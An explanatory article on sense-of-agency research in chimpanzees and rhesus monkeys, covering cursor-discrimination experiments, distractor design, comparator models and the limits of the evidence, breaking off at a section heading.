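# Sense of agency experiments in chimpanzees and monkeys

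## What is the sense of agency, and how is it tested without words?

The sense of agency is the experience, or the registering, of being the cause of an action and its effects. Someone who flicks a switch and sees a lamp come on normally senses that they caused both the finger movement and the light. Psychologists have studied this sense in people for decades, partly because it sometimes fails. Some people with schizophrenia, for example, report that an outside force moves their limbs. Since about 2010, a handful of researchers have looked for something comparable in chimpanzees and rhesus monkeys. They teach an animal to steer a cursor on a screen, add a second cursor that moves independently, and reward the animal for picking out the one it controls. Both species have learned to do this, but researchers dispute whether the animals have a unified model of themselves that connects their actions,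 bodies and past, or have only learned to match their hand movements to what the screen shows.

The definition includes the words "or the registering" so that it can cover animals. *Predictive processes linking sense of agency and fatigue* (Pizzolla, Marotta and colleagues, 2026) defines the human sense of agency as the subjective experience of causing one's own actions and their consequences. Experimenters can't check what a monkey experiences, but they can check whether it distinguishes the events it causes from those it doesn't, which it might do with or without an accompanying feeling.

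### Moving an arm and owning it

When a physiotherapist lifts a patient's arm, the patient still feels that the arm is hers, but not that she raised it. She has body ownership, which means registering a body part as one's own whether or not one is moving it, but she lacks agency over the movement. Steering a crane is roughly the reverse, since the operator moves something he would not ordinarily count as part of his body.

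Kalckert and Ehrsson separated the sense of agency from the feeling that a body part is one's own, in an experiment that Jahanian Najafabadi, Longo and Liepelt (2026) describe in *The dynamic bodily self across lifespan*. The volunteer's real hand was hidden, while a wooden model hand in a latex glove lay in view. The model's fingers moved either in time with the hidden fingers or out of time with them. In some trials the volunteers moved their own fingers, and in others the experimenter moved the fingers for them. When the movements were in time, volunteers felt strongly that the model hand was theirs in both cases, but they felt strongly that they controlled it only when they moved their own fingers.

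The passive condition is also a useful control in other studies. Rossetti (2025) had 30 people with schizophrenia and 30 without it press a switch to turn on a light bulb in one condition, and had an automated switch move their finger in the other. The finger moved in both conditions, but participants moved it themselves only in the first.

Ownership and agency affect each other. Jahanian Najafabadi and colleagues review evidence that controlling an object makes people more likely to feel that it is part of their body. They also use "agency" more loosely than most, extending it to involuntary movements such as a flinch at a loud noise. The cursor experiments need the narrower sense because they depend on the animal's voluntary movements.

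### Feeling, judgement, and other agents

Pizzolla and colleagues distinguish the feeling of agency from the judgement of agency. The feeling is immediate and arises as part of acting, without deliberation. The judgement comes afterwards, when a person considers whether she was the one who acted, and it draws on beliefs and context as well as on the movement. For example, someone who presses buttons during a video game's demonstration sequence may feel in control for a few seconds and then judge, correctly, that the game was playing by itself.

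Researchers measure the judgement by asking people for it. In a task in *Preserved Self-Awareness following Extensive Bilateral Brain Damage to the Insula*, people had ten seconds to move a blue box onto a green one with a mouse, and then rated their control over the blue box from 0 to 100. The experimenters had secretly varied how much of the time the mouse worked.

The feeling is harder to measure, and researchers mostly infer it from its effects on perception. One is sensory attenuation, in which people perceive a sound or touch they produce themselves as weaker than the same one from an outside source. Another is intentional binding, in which the time between a voluntary action and its result seems shorter than it is.

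Caspar, Desantis and colleagues (2016), in *The Sense of Agency as Tracking Control*, used binding to test whether people feel agency simply because an action has the intended result. Participants first learned that one finger produced one tone and another finger a second tone. Their own hand was hidden beneath a robot hand controlled by a sensor glove. In the test phase, the robot moved either the same finger as the participant or the wrong one, the tone was either the expected one or the other, and participants estimated the delay between keypress and tone. When the robot moved the same finger, they judged the delay to the expected tone shorter, at about 397 milliseconds against 444 for the unexpected one. When the robot moved the wrong finger, they no longer judged the delay to the expected tone shorter.

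Caspar and colleagues conclude that agency depends partly on tracking, in real time, the steps between an action and its outcome. This counts against pure goal matching, the idea that people judge control by whether the outcome fits their aim, whatever the details of the movement. I would treat the conclusion with caution because it rests on the interaction between tone and robot. When the tone was the expected one, a wrong robot finger did not by itself make the delay seem longer.

 

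A second experiment used a measure that requires no report, the N1, which is an early electrical response of the brain to sound. The expected tone evoked a weaker N1, again only when the robot had moved the right finger.

Illness can affect the feeling of agency and the judgement of agency differently. People with functional movement disorders make movements that look voluntary but feel involuntary to them. Pizzolla and colleagues cite studies in which these patients show reduced sensory attenuation, while their explicit judgements about who acted stay relatively intact.

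Recognising agency in others is a separate ability from sensing one's own. In *Chimpanzees attribute agency to virtual animals, but not to self-propelled shapes*, Rapport Munro, Allritz and colleagues (2026) had six chimpanzees lose virtual prey to on-screen competitors. The chimpanzees banged, gestured and vocalised at monkey-shaped competitors far more often than at a cube or a pyramid. Whether the competitor moved by itself made no significant difference across the group (p = 0.06), though it did for two of the six animals individually. A chimpanzee could be very good at spotting other agents and still be unable to tell which of two cursors it is moving.

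### How a nervous system could tell

People can't tickle themselves, or not well, and the usual explanation of the sense of agency starts from this fact. *Sense of agency at a temporally-delayed gaze-contingent display* summarizes that explanation. When a woman strokes her own palm, her brain sends a command to the muscles of the stroking hand and keeps a copy of it, called the efference copy. A forward model, a process that predicts the sensory result of a motor command, uses the copy to predict what the palm should feel and when. A comparator then compares the prediction with the actual touch. If the difference is small, the touch registers as self-caused and the brain largely cancels it. When a friend strokes her palm, her brain has no command to copy and so makes no prediction, and the palm tickles. The cancellation also weakens as the delay between the movement and the touch grows, as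 expected if the prediction includes timing.

The same reasoning applies to a cursor. An animal that has practised with a trackball can learn that rolling the ball left moves the cursor left, immediately and at a certain speed. If the cursor does something else, its movement does not match what the animal expects. These steps do not require an idea of oneself, and the comparison is simple enough to write as a formula, which is why the comparator is so important to the sceptical reading of the animal results.

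Few researchers now think that the comparator fully explains the sense of agency in people. Jahanian Najafabadi and colleagues describe a two-step account in which the comparison is one cue among several, alongside the prior intention to act and how well the result matches the goal. The brain first weights each cue by its reliability in the situation, then uses the combined evidence to judge who acted. Older people and new users of a prosthesis, whose internal signals about the limb are less precise, may rely more on vision. An animal choosing between two cursors could also be using one cue or several, and a correct choice alone does not show which.

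### Rewarding the answer

An experimenter can ask a person "did you do that?". The question tells the participant which feature of the situation matters and also collects the answer. Monkeys can't be tested this way. According to the abstract of *Launch! Self-agency as a Discriminative Cue for Humans (Homo sapiens) and Monkeys*, animals "cannot receive agency instructions or make agency declarations".

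Experimenters can test for a sense of agency without words by rewarding correct choices with food. In a self-agency task, the subject must pick out the event or object it is controlling. The animal moves one cursor while a distractor (a cursor it does not control) also moves, and it gets a treat for choosing its own. Over many trials, the rewards teach the animal what the task is, and its choices serve as answers. With two cursors, guessing earns the treat half the time, so the experimenter looks at whether the animal chooses correctly more than 50 percent of the time.

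According to Live Science's *Amazing! Chimps Play Video Games and Grasp Who's Who*, the Japanese team behind the first chimpanzee cursor study used a test developed for people with schizophrenia. Daprati, Franck and colleagues (1997) reported an earlier experiment with the same logic in *Looking for the agent*. Thirty people with schizophrenia and 30 without made simple finger and wrist movements without being able to see their hand. A television screen showed, in real time, either that hand or someone else's, which made the same movement or a different one. The participants had to say whether the hand on the screen was theirs.

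The trials were hard when the other hand made the same movement as the participant's. Healthy participants then mistook it for their own about 30 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for patients without delusions of influence (the belief that outside forces control one's actions) and 80 percent for patients with them. The patients' typical mistake was to claim movements that were not theirs, which is a little surprising in people who complain that their actions belong to someone else. This suggests a general difficulty in telling their own actions from another person's.

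A hand is awkward for testing the sense of agency because it is a body part. *Bodily Experience in Schizophrenia* relays Waters and Badcock's objection that judging whether a seen movement is one's own also requires implicit knowledge of one's body as a moving object. Some of the errors may therefore come from disturbed body ownership, even if the sense of agency is intact. A cursor mostly avoids this problem because it doesn't look like a hand, and a chimpanzee has no reason to think of one white dot as more its own than another until movement begins.

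The test therefore depends on the design of the distractor. An animal gets food for the right choice whatever its reason for making it, so it will use any cue that works. If the distractor were a different colour or slower, the animal could learn to choose by colour or speed alone. Suppose the two looked identical and moved at the same average speed, but a computer drew the distractor's path as a smooth line. A chimpanzee's own path wobbles and overshoots, so the animal could learn to touch the wobbly one. That rule would work just as well for a chimpanzee watching a recording and controlling nothing.

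The distractor therefore has to match the controlled cursor in appearance, speed and style of movement. The neatest way to match the style is to replay a path the same subject produced on an earlier trial. Live Science reports that the chimpanzees saw two identical white cursors, with the uncontrolled one based on recordings of how each animal had played before. The replay has the animal's own wobble but no connection to what its hand is doing now, and the experiment tests whether the animal can detect that connection.

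The distractor can also match the subject's movements too closely. If it made the same movement at the same moment, the subject could hardly tell the two apart, and a failure would mean little. Daprati and colleagues' hardest trials come close to this, and healthy adults got nearly a third of them wrong. A good distractor moves the way the subject does, but with independent timing.

Experiments also need to control for the goal of the movement. Kaneko and Tomonaga (2010), in *Relative Contributions of Kinematical Information and Goal Representation*, gave chimpanzees and people a choice of targets to hit and showed them two cursors, their own and a distractor. The chimpanzees took longer to find their own cursor when the distractor was heading for the same target as they were. People showed no such effect. Kaneko and Tomonaga infer that chimpanzees rely more on the goal of the action than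 on kinematic information, meaning the direction, speed and timing of the movement. If so, when the distractor always heads somewhere else, a chimpanzee could do well by choosing the cursor that goes to its intended target, without checking closely whether that cursor follows its hand.

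## Can chimpanzees tell which cursor they control?

Almost all the evidence on this question comes from one laboratory at Kyoto University's Primate Research Institute, where Takaaki Kaneko worked with his supervisor, Masaki Tomonaga. In *The perception of self-agency in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)* (2011), they reported that three chimpanzees could pick out the cursor they were moving. Earlier research on the self in animals had mostly used mirrors. A chimpanzee that wipes paint off its face in front of a mirror has recognised its reflection, but this doesn't show how. Kaneko and Tomonaga wanted to test for a specific mechanism, the comparator.

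### Training and the course of a trial

The three chimpanzees, all adult females, first had to learn to use a trackball, a ball in a socket that works like a computer mouse. They used it to steer a white cursor around a touch-sensitive screen and hit green rectangular targets. Kaneko told Live Science that the team at first had no idea how to teach the animals to use the device, and that he and his colleagues sometimes lay flat on the floor to draw the chimpanzees' attention to the ball.

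The researchers then added the distractor. *I control therefore I am* (Banguet and Hood, 2011), a report for the news agency AFP, describes a trial. The chimpanzee put a finger on the screen to start. She rolled the ball to move one cursor, while the computer moved the other along a path she had produced earlier. When she hit a target or time ran out, she touched the cursor she thought was hers, and she got a bit of apple or a raisin if she was right.

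The touch at the end is important because a chimpanzee could roll the ball towards a target and see a white dot reach it without knowing which of the two dots she had been moving. The touch also uses a different movement from the steering, so she can't get it right just by continuing what her hand was already doing.

All three chimpanzees chose correctly more than 90 percent of the time, according to Banguet and Hood. Live Science gives a single figure of 99 percent. Both figures are for the version of the test in which the trackball worked normally and the chimpanzee chose between two cursors. They are compatible if the 99 percent is an average or the best animal's score, but the article doesn't specify which.

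Either figure is far above the 50 percent expected from guessing. Even with only 20 trials, a chimpanzee that guessed would get 18 or more right about once in 5,000 runs. So the animals were using something to tell the cursors apart. They were unlikely to be relying on the style of movement, since the distractor was a replayed cursor.

### Disconnecting the trackball

A replay can still differ from a live cursor in ways the experimenter didn't intend. If the targets changed place from trial to trial, a replayed path would head for where a target used to be. The chimpanzee could then score well by touching whichever dot ended up on a target, without registering that she had moved anything. Psychologists call this simple associative responding, in which rewards teach an animal to respond to how a scene looks without having to work out what caused what.

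Kaneko and Tomonaga ran a second experiment to rule this out. In one condition, the test was the same as before. In the other, they disconnected the trackball, so the chimpanzee could still roll it but neither cursor responded. Instead, one cursor replayed a path she had previously steered, and the other replayed the movement of an earlier distractor.

This setup looks like an ordinary trial, but the chimpanzee's hand movements no longer affect the screen. If she chooses by how the cursors look, she should still pick the path she once steered about as often as usual, because it looks the same as when she steered it. If she relies on the connection between her hand and the screen, she should do badly, because that cue is gone. The researchers concluded that simple associative responses could not explain their animals' performance, which by this reasoning means that the animals did much worse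 with the ball disconnected.

I think the dead-trackball control shows that the chimpanzees weren't choosing only by what was on the screen. The dead ball might have upset them, so that they lost interest and touched a dot at random even if they could have chosen correctly by appearance. But a chimpanzee who had only ever gone by appearance would have had little reason to care that the ball had stopped working. To be put off by it, she would have to notice that neither cursor followed her hand, which is most of what the experiment was meant to demonstrate.

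Disconnecting the ball does less to rule out learned rules that combine the screen with the hand than rules based on a cursor's appearance. A chimpanzee rewarded with the same raisins could learn to touch the dot that goes left when her hand goes left. With the ball disconnected, neither dot would follow her hand, so this rule would fail, just as a richer sense of being the cause would.

Whether this counts against the chimpanzees depends on how the sense of agency is defined. If it requires only registering that one is in control, an animal that reliably picks the cursor that follows its hand has a good part of what is needed. The test with the disconnected trackball doesn't help to decide whether chimpanzees have a sense of agency that includes some idea of oneself as the one acting.

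The control also doesn't show whether the chimpanzee uses an efference copy, the feeling of her hand moving, or the sight of it, because all three could help her identify the cursor only when the ball worked. To separate them, an experimenter would have to move her hand on the ball, as in the passive conditions of the human experiments, and see whether she still picked the cursor it controlled.

### Adding a delay or a tilt

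The third experiment tested only the best of the three chimpanzees. The researchers either delayed the cursor's response to the trackball or rotated the cursor's direction of movement, so that rolling the ball straight up, for example, would send the cursor up and to one side. They wanted to find out whether she was matching the cursor to her hand by when it moved, by the direction it moved, or by both. A rotation should not affect an animal that uses only timing, because a rotated cursor still starts and stops when the hand does.

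The delays and the changes in angle both hurt her performance. Kaneko and Tomonaga concluded that the monitoring covers both time and space. The press reports describe the delays as slight but don't give their length or the size of the angles, so it is unclear from them how small a mismatch of either kind she could detect.

Live Science adds that performance under these distortions was worse than chance. The article refers to "chimp performance" in general, but the experiment had one subject, so the result describes her and not the species. The 99 percent result comes from trials in which the cursor followed the ball exactly, while the below-chance result comes from trials in which the researchers deliberately distorted its movement, so they are not conflicting results from the same test.

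If the distortion had only hidden the connection between the chimpanzee's hand and her cursor, she would have had to guess, and she would have been right about half the time. She scored below chance, which means she chose the distractor more often than her own cursor. The article gives no score, so the shortfall may have been small enough to be luck. If it was real, a plausible explanation is that she chose the cursor that moved more like the one she was used to, since the distractor replayed a normal run while her own cursor lagged or veered. That would be a sensible strategy in ordinary trials, but it isn't the same as detecting which cursor she was moving at that moment.

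Besides disrupting the match between hand and screen, the distortions made it harder to get the cursor to the target. If the cursor's path is rotated by an angle θ and the chimpanzee aims straight at a target a distance d away without correcting, the cursor ends up 2d·sin(θ/2) from the target. With a target 10 centimetres away and a rotation of 30 degrees, it would miss by about 5 centimetres. A delay has a similar though weaker effect, because anyone steering with a lag tends to overshoot and then overcorrect. The drop in performance could therefore mean that she was checking either the details of the movement or whether the cursor was going where she wanted. Kaneko and Tomonaga's next study was about this difference.

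### The path or the target?

A chimpanzee could recognise her cursor by its path (kinematic information) or by its target (goal matching). Kaneko and Tomonaga suggested in a 2010 conference report that chimpanzees use the target, and they published the full study in 2012.

Kaneko and Tomonaga (2012), in *Relative contributions of goal representation and kinematic information to self-monitoring*, gave the same kind of task to chimpanzees and people. Participants moved a cursor to hit targets while a distractor cursor moved on the same screen, and they had to work out which cursor they controlled. Sometimes the distractor also headed for the target, but its detailed movement still did not follow the participant's hand, so its path contained enough information to tell the cursors apart.

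The chimpanzees found it hard to tell whether they controlled the distractor when it was moving towards the target. People did well whether or not the distractor's apparent goal was the same as theirs. The chimpanzees' difficulty fits their slower searches in the conference version.

Kaneko and Tomonaga again infer that chimpanzees rely primarily on the goal, and add that people combine goal and path efficiently. In the conference version, they connect this with research on imitation, which shows that chimpanzees have trouble copying another individual's movements but can reproduce the result. If chimpanzees pay more attention to outcomes than to movements when they watch others, they may well do the same with their own actions. The researchers suggest that the ability to monitor one's own movements flexibly evolved further in the human line.

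The evidence supports the claim that chimpanzees use the goal, but it supports less strongly the claim that they make little use of the path. A chimpanzee who used only the goal could not tell which of two cursors heading for the same target was hers, so she would have to guess or wait until they separated. The conference version reports that such trials took longer, which suggests that the animals usually did find the right cursor, perhaps by turning to how it moved.

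The difference between the species has other possible explanations. When two cursors approach the same target, they also approach each other, and identical dots are harder to track when they are close together. People may be better at this kind of visual tracking. They can also follow instructions, and most have moved a cursor before. The chimpanzees learned about cursors only in tasks where the goal was to hit a target, which may have taught them to care more about targets than they otherwise would.

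Another problem with the conference version is that participants could aim at either target on the screen, so their own choices helped determine which trials were the difficult ones, in which the distractor headed for the same target. Kaneko and Tomonaga describe these cases as accidental, but a chimpanzee who was already unsure which cursor was hers might have followed the distractor towards its target. Her confusion would then have caused both the shared target and the slow response. An experiment that told the animal which target to hit, and assigned the distractor's target at random, would avoid this.

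A chimpanzee who judged purely by goals should have tolerated a slight delay in the cursor's movement, because the delay doesn't change the cursor's destination. The best performer in the 2011 study did not tolerate it. Either the delay disturbed her steering enough to spoil her aim, or she was also using the timing of the movement. If she was using timing, chimpanzees and people would differ only in how much they rely on goals and timing, and I think this is the safer reading.

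### Steering by one kind of information and judging by another

Chimpanzees relied little on the path to judge which cursor they controlled, but used it effectively to correct a movement that was going off course, according to Kaneko's Japanese summary of the whole project for the body that funded it from 2009 to 2011. Kaneko and Tomonaga (2014), in *Differential reliance of chimpanzees and humans on automatic and deliberate control*, also found that chimpanzees and people adjusted their limb movements in similar ways when they received wrong feedback during a reach.

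The chimpanzee's motor system acts on information about the cursor's path, but this information seems to have little influence on which cursor she chooses. Kaneko suspects that chimpanzees and humans differ at the stage where an individual becomes explicitly aware of a mismatch between what was expected and what happened, though he presents this as a guess. Humans, too, constantly make small corrections to their movements without noticing.

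If a single representation of "what I am doing" guided both steering a cursor and choosing which cursor was under control, the same information should be available for both. These chimpanzees seem to use different information for each, which suggests separate processes with limited communication between them. This is not strong evidence against a unified model of the self, because people also correct movements unconsciously, and few would conclude from this that people lack such a model.

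Kaneko raised a more basic doubt early in the project, in his annual report *チンパンジーにおける「行為する自己」の認識* (roughly, "Chimpanzees' recognition of the acting self"; Kaneko, 2009). He suggested that chimpanzees may be sensitive to how far an event departs from what they intended without sorting events into "mine" and "not mine" as people do. On this view, a chimpanzee can notice that one cursor fits her intention better than another without having a category for things she caused.

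The two-cursor test can't show whether a chimpanzee recognizes a cursor as her own or only picks the one that better matches her movements, because one of the two is always hers. The volunteers of Daprati and colleagues had a harder task in this respect, since they saw one hand and had to say whether it was theirs. An equivalent test for chimpanzees would show a single cursor, sometimes live and sometimes replayed, and offer one response for each case. Alternatively, the test could keep two cursors and add a "neither" button. A chimpanzee who pressed it when the trackball was disconnected would be doing more than comparing the cursors.

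### How far the results go

Coverage in 2011 claimed more than the experiments could support. Banguet and Hood opened their report by stating that chimpanzees are self-aware. *Chimpanzees are self-starters* (2011), a notice from the journal's publisher, the Royal Society, was more restrained and described recognising when one controls something as one key part of the human sense of self. The paper concludes that chimpanzees and humans share the basic processes "underlying the sense of being an independent agent". Even this goes somewhat beyond the data, since it assumes that people succeed at such tasks by the same process as the chimpanzees, but the 2012 study found that the two species use different information.

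All three chimpanzees individually scored far above chance on the two-cursor test, which shows that at least some chimpanzees can do it. Three animals are too few to show how common the ability is. All three were also adult females who had been through the same training at the same institute, so the experiment can't show whether males, juveniles or wild chimpanzees could do the task. The findings about delay and tilt are much weaker evidence about chimpanzees in general, because they come from one animal, whom the researchers chose for being the best. Another chimpanzee might have relied on timing alone, or on direction alone.

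The training and food rewards also limit the conclusions. The chimpanzees learned to steer and were rewarded for every correct choice, so the experiments show what they could learn to report. They don't show whether, without a food reward, a chimpanzee pays attention to the difference between what she causes and what merely happens. Presumably she does to some extent, because an animal that never distinguished the two would struggle to climb a tree. But the experiments don't measure this, and the animals may have acquired the skill in the laboratory and used it nowhere else.

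Nobody seems to have published a replication of the cursor test with other chimpanzees by October 2026, although a small study could easily have been missed. The same two researchers ran the follow-up studies. Rapport Munro and colleagues recently tested how chimpanzees respond to other agents, not whether they recognise their own actions. The best available check on the Kyoto results therefore comes from other researchers, who gave much the same problem to rhesus monkeys, a more distantly related species.

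## Can rhesus monkeys tell which cursor they control?

Two studies by the psychologist Justin Couchman found that rhesus monkeys can pick out the cursor they control more often than they would by guessing. He ran the first, with four monkeys and one kind of distractor, as a doctoral student at the University at Buffalo. The second, published in 2015, had six monkeys and three kinds of distractor. It is more informative because the monkeys did best against a distractor that moved at the same time as their own cursor and covered the same distance.

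Couchman chose rhesus monkeys because they don't recognise themselves in mirrors, yet do well on tests of metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own mental states. In these tests an animal can answer a question for a reward or use a response that means "I don't know". J. David Smith and colleagues gave such a test to a dolphin, which answered the easy questions and skipped the hard ones. Rhesus monkeys have since passed visual versions.

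In *The Monkeys Know What's Up*, a Pacific Standard article for general readers, Couchman argues that neither kind of test is enough. An animal that skips a hard question seems to be monitoring its own mind, but it isn't directly reporting anything about itself. An animal that touches a mark on its head after seeing it in a mirror directly reports something about itself, but only about its body. Couchman wanted a task in which the animal had to keep track of what it meant to do and then indicate which action was its own.

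### An earlier race against the computer

In an earlier study, *Using a computerized testing system to investigate the preconceptual self*, Jorgensen, Suomi and Hopkins (1995) described a competitive task called CHASE. The subject controlled one image and had to reach a target before a second image controlled by the computer. In preliminary experiments, chimpanzees, young children and adults seemed to recognise which image they controlled. Capuchins, small monkeys from Central and South America, either couldn't tell or couldn't use what they knew to win.

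The chimpanzee result came 16 years before the Kyoto study and from different researchers, so it gives the Kyoto findings a little outside support. The capuchin result is harder to interpret because a race measures both recognition and steering skill. The computer's efficiency at moving its image affected the capuchins most, and Jorgensen and colleagues suggest that the monkeys may have needed more time to work out which image they controlled. But an efficient opponent also reaches the target sooner, so it would beat a monkey that knew which image it controlled but steered poorly.

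Couchman's task avoided this problem. His monkeys moved a cursor for a few seconds and gave their answer afterwards, with no opponent to beat.

### A distractor that partly follows the hand

In *Self-agency in rhesus monkeys*, Couchman (2012) trained monkeys and people to move an icon with a joystick while a distractor icon partially matched their movements. The subjects were 40 undergraduates and four male monkeys at Georgia State University's Language Research Center, according to the University at Buffalo's announcement of the study, *Rhesus Monkeys Have a Form of Self Awareness* (2011). After moving, each subject had to choose the icon it had controlled from an array that included the distractor. Both species chose correctly more often than chance, though the announcement gives no scores.

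The monkeys were probably skilled with a joystick before they saw a distractor. *Can Rhesus Monkey Learn Executive Attention?*, a separate study of four adult males at the same centre, describes test stations attached to the animals' home enclosures, each with a monitor, a joystick and a pellet dispenser. Those monkeys had long histories of cognitive testing.

The distractor's partial match with the joystick makes the problem harder. If the distractor moved independently of the joystick, a monkey could let go of the stick and see which icon stopped. A distractor that follows the joystick some of the time will sometimes stop too, so the monkey has to compare the icons for longer or in more detail.

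The task gets harder as the distractor matches the joystick more often. Suppose the distractor copies the joystick in a share m of moments and moves independently in the rest, and the monkey checks k moments before choosing between two icons. The distractor will have matched the joystick at all k moments with probability m^k. The monkey can only guess on those trials, so it would choose correctly on 1 − m^k/2 of all trials. If it checks five moments, it scores about 98 percent when half the moments match and about 70 percent when nine-tenths match. A score above chance therefore shows that the monkeys can detect some difference between the icons, but not how small a difference they can detect.

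The array also complicates what counts as chance. If it held four icons, a monkey choosing at random would be right a quarter of the time. But if only two of the four had been on the screen during the movement, a monkey that remembered those two could be right half the time without knowing which one it had steered. A stricter test compares how often the monkey chooses its own icon with how often it chooses the distractor, the other icon that moved. Only a clear preference for its own icon is evidence that the monkey knew which one it controlled.

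Couchman concludes that rhesus monkeys have "some understanding of self-agency". In the University at Buffalo announcement, he also argues that if the monkeys recognise themselves as the cause of certain actions, they probably understand that they are entities independent of their environment. This inference relies on an analogy with people, in whom the sense of agency and self-awareness are closely related. The experiment does not test it, because a monkey could choose the icon that followed the joystick without any idea of itself as a separate entity.

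### Three ways for a distractor to move

In the 2015 study, Couchman gave six monkeys from the same centre a similar task but changed how the distractor moved. Sometimes it moved at random, and sometimes it partly matched the joystick, as before. In the new condition it moved exactly opposite to the monkey's own cursor, so when the cursor went left, the distractor went right by the same amount. After a few seconds the monkey chose its cursor from a list. The monkeys could identify their own cursor, and they did so best when the distractor moved opposite to it.

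Couchman also ran two experiments with people, one before and one after the monkey experiment. Pacific Standard gives the number of students as 40. In the first experiment, the students steered a cursor among several distractors. On some questions they had to identify the cursor they controlled, and on others they had to find a distractor using visual cues alone.

A random cursor may stand out because it wanders in a way that no one steers, so a person or a monkey could do well by noticing the odd movement and choosing the other cursor. The visual questions test how easily people can spot each movement by sight, and the experimenter can compare this baseline with how well people find the cursor they control. If people find their own cursor easily even when the visual search is hard, they are probably using something besides vision.

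The baseline has a weakness because students searching for a distractor while steering can use their hand movements to rule out their own cursor, even when told to go by sight. A cleaner baseline would come from people who watched recordings of the same trials without steering, since they would see the same things but have no hand movements to compare them with.

The last experiment indicated that people, like the monkeys, use both perceptual information and information about their own agency to make these decisions. So an overall score doesn't show how much of an animal's success comes from each. The comparison between distractors is more useful for this, and Couchman bases the main argument on it.

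### The argument from the opposite cursor

Couchman considers whether his subjects were just tracking the cursors by eye. He cites the human subjects' verbal reports, which indicated that they weren't. Monkeys can't give such reports, so for them he relies on the opposite cursor. In Pacific Standard he points out that it has the same visual characteristics as the subject's own, since it moves at the same time and over the same distance. Only the subject's own cursor does what the subject is trying to do. Both species found it easier to tell their own movements from opposing ones, so Couchman concludes that they were using their intentions as well as what they saw.

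The opposite cursor always moves at the same speed as the monkey's own cursor, but in the opposite direction. A monkey that judged only by how fast a cursor moves, when it starts and stops, how far it travels or how much it wobbles could not tell the two apart, so it would have to guess and would be right half the time. It should do better against the random cursor, which can differ from its own in speed or smoothness. If the monkeys relied only on such cues, the opposite cursor should therefore have been the hardest of the three distractors to reject, or at best no easier than the others, but they found it the easiest.

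This is good evidence against the simplest visual strategies, but it doesn't rule out those that use direction. Suppose a monkey usually pushes the joystick to the right. Its cursor then usually goes right, and it can learn from the rewards to choose whichever cursor went right. This rule is nearly perfect against the opposite cursor, which goes left whenever the monkey's goes right. A random cursor also goes right about half the time, and the rule doesn't help on those trials, so a monkey that always pushed right would score about 75 percent. A partly matching cursor goes right more often, which brings the score closer to 50. A pushing habit combined with a purely visual rule could therefore make the opposite distractor the easiest. Records of the directions in which each monkey pushed would show whether it had such a habit, and telling the monkey where to move on each trial would prevent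 a habit from helping.

The opposite cursor may also be easier to keep apart from the monkey's own because it ends up further away. If the two start together and the monkey moves its cursor 5 centimetres, the opposite cursor ends up 10 centimetres from it. A random cursor that travels the same distance in an unrelated direction ends up about 7 centimetres away (root mean square), and a partly matching one stays closer. This separation could explain why the monkeys did better against the opposite cursor than against the others, but not why they beat chance, because distance alone doesn't show which cursor the monkey controls.

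A more basic difficulty is that a monkey causes the movements of the opposite cursor as reliably as those of its own. If it stops pushing, both cursors stop. Someone who pushes a boat's tiller left to turn right still controls the boat. One cursor counted as the monkey's "own" because it moved in the direction the monkey had learned to expect. The task therefore tests whether a monkey can recognise the cursor that moves as the monkey intended, which is narrower than recognising everything it causes.

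Couchman compares his result to a thief trying to snatch your phone while you hold on to it, each of you pulling in opposite directions. He writes that rhesus monkeys could identify their own pulling and the thief's. But the thief decides when and how hard to pull, while the opposite cursor only reverses the monkey's movements. The random cursor is more like the thief because it moves whether or not the monkey does, although it doesn't oppose the monkey. The monkeys had more trouble telling their own cursor from the random one than from the opposite one.

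Comparator theories predict an advantage for the opposite cursor too, because its movement differs as much as possible from the expected movement. Couchman argues against explanations that use vision alone, so that argument does not apply if the animal compares what it sees with what its hand is doing.

### How the monkey test differs from the chimpanzee test

The chimpanzees and monkeys both answered after moving a cursor. A chimpanzee touched one of two identical dots where it lay on the screen, so it only had to know where its own dot was. A monkey had to remember which icon it had moved and pick it from a list.

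The list makes the monkey's success slightly more impressive, because the monkey can't just keep its eye on one spot and must still remember, after the movement ends, which icon it controlled. The interval was short, though, so the choice is weak evidence about memory for past actions in general.

The list also adds a risk, because its icons must look different for an animal to choose among them, and the animal can learn to prefer a particular look. If the joystick always moved the same icon, a monkey could earn every reward by choosing that icon without watching the movement. The icons' roles must therefore change from trial to trial. The identical dots used in Kyoto avoided this problem.

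The chimpanzees were also steering towards targets, and later work suggested that they judged control largely by whether a cursor was heading where they wanted. Couchman describes his monkeys as just moving for a few seconds. Without a visible target, a monkey is less able to judge control by the outcome and has more reason to attend to the movement itself. It may still have chosen a goal of its own, such as reaching a corner, and a cursor moving the opposite way would clearly miss it.

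The tasks also differed greatly in their distractors. The Kyoto experiments used a replayed cursor, which moved in the animal's own style, while Couchman's task used a cursor that a computer moved at random during the trial. The random cursor lacked that style, so success against it is weaker evidence of agency than success against a replay.

The partly matching cursor is a stricter test in one respect. Some of its movement matches the joystick as the monkey steers, so the monkey can't reject it just by noticing whether it responds to the hand. But a computer that switches between copying the joystick and doing something else may produce visible jerks at the changeover, and the monkey could learn to avoid the jerky cursor. The opposite cursor has no such jerks and moves in the monkey's own style throughout. Of Couchman's three distractors, it looks most like the monkey's cursor, although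 its relation to the hand is the easiest to detect.

In *The modal-modular model of animal self-representation*, a review of how animals take their own bodies and actions into account, Khvatov (2026) says that tests of agency are among those that need especially cautious interpretation, because success may partly reflect associative learning, motor control and a general sensitivity to causes. For him, strong evidence includes behaviour that changes when the experimenter alters the link between action and effect, and that transfers to new conditions. He also asks for yoked controls, in which an animal experiences the same events without controlling them.

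Couchman's comparison of distractors partly meets these criteria, since it varies how the distractor relates to the joystick. It lacks a yoked condition like the disconnected trackball in Kyoto, which would be especially useful for testing the right-hand habit described above. While the monkey pushed a disconnected joystick, an experimenter could replay a trial in which the two cursors had moved in exactly opposite directions. A monkey that had learned to choose the cursor going right would choose it as often as before, while one that relied on the link between its hand and the screen would perform at chance.

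This sample is also small. The six monkeys are twice as many as the three chimpanzees, but they came from one research centre, as did the four in the earlier study, and some may have taken part in both. The result was also reported for the group, which could hide differences between animals, such as one monkey that had mastered the task and another that favoured one direction. A later paper that Smith co-wrote, *Launch! Self-agency as a Discriminative Cue for Humans (Homo sapiens) and Monkeys*, still described self-agency as under-researched in animals and introduced a new task instead of repeating this one with more monkeys.

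## Could a simple match between movement and feedback explain the results?

A mechanism that compares movement with feedback, without any concept of self, could produce most of the high scores in the cursor studies. Written as a calculation, this comparison accounts well for the monkeys' success against the opposite cursor and could account for the chimpanzees' confusion over shared targets. It less easily explains why one chimpanzee failed when Kaneko and Tomonaga slightly distorted her cursor.

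### The comparator as a formula

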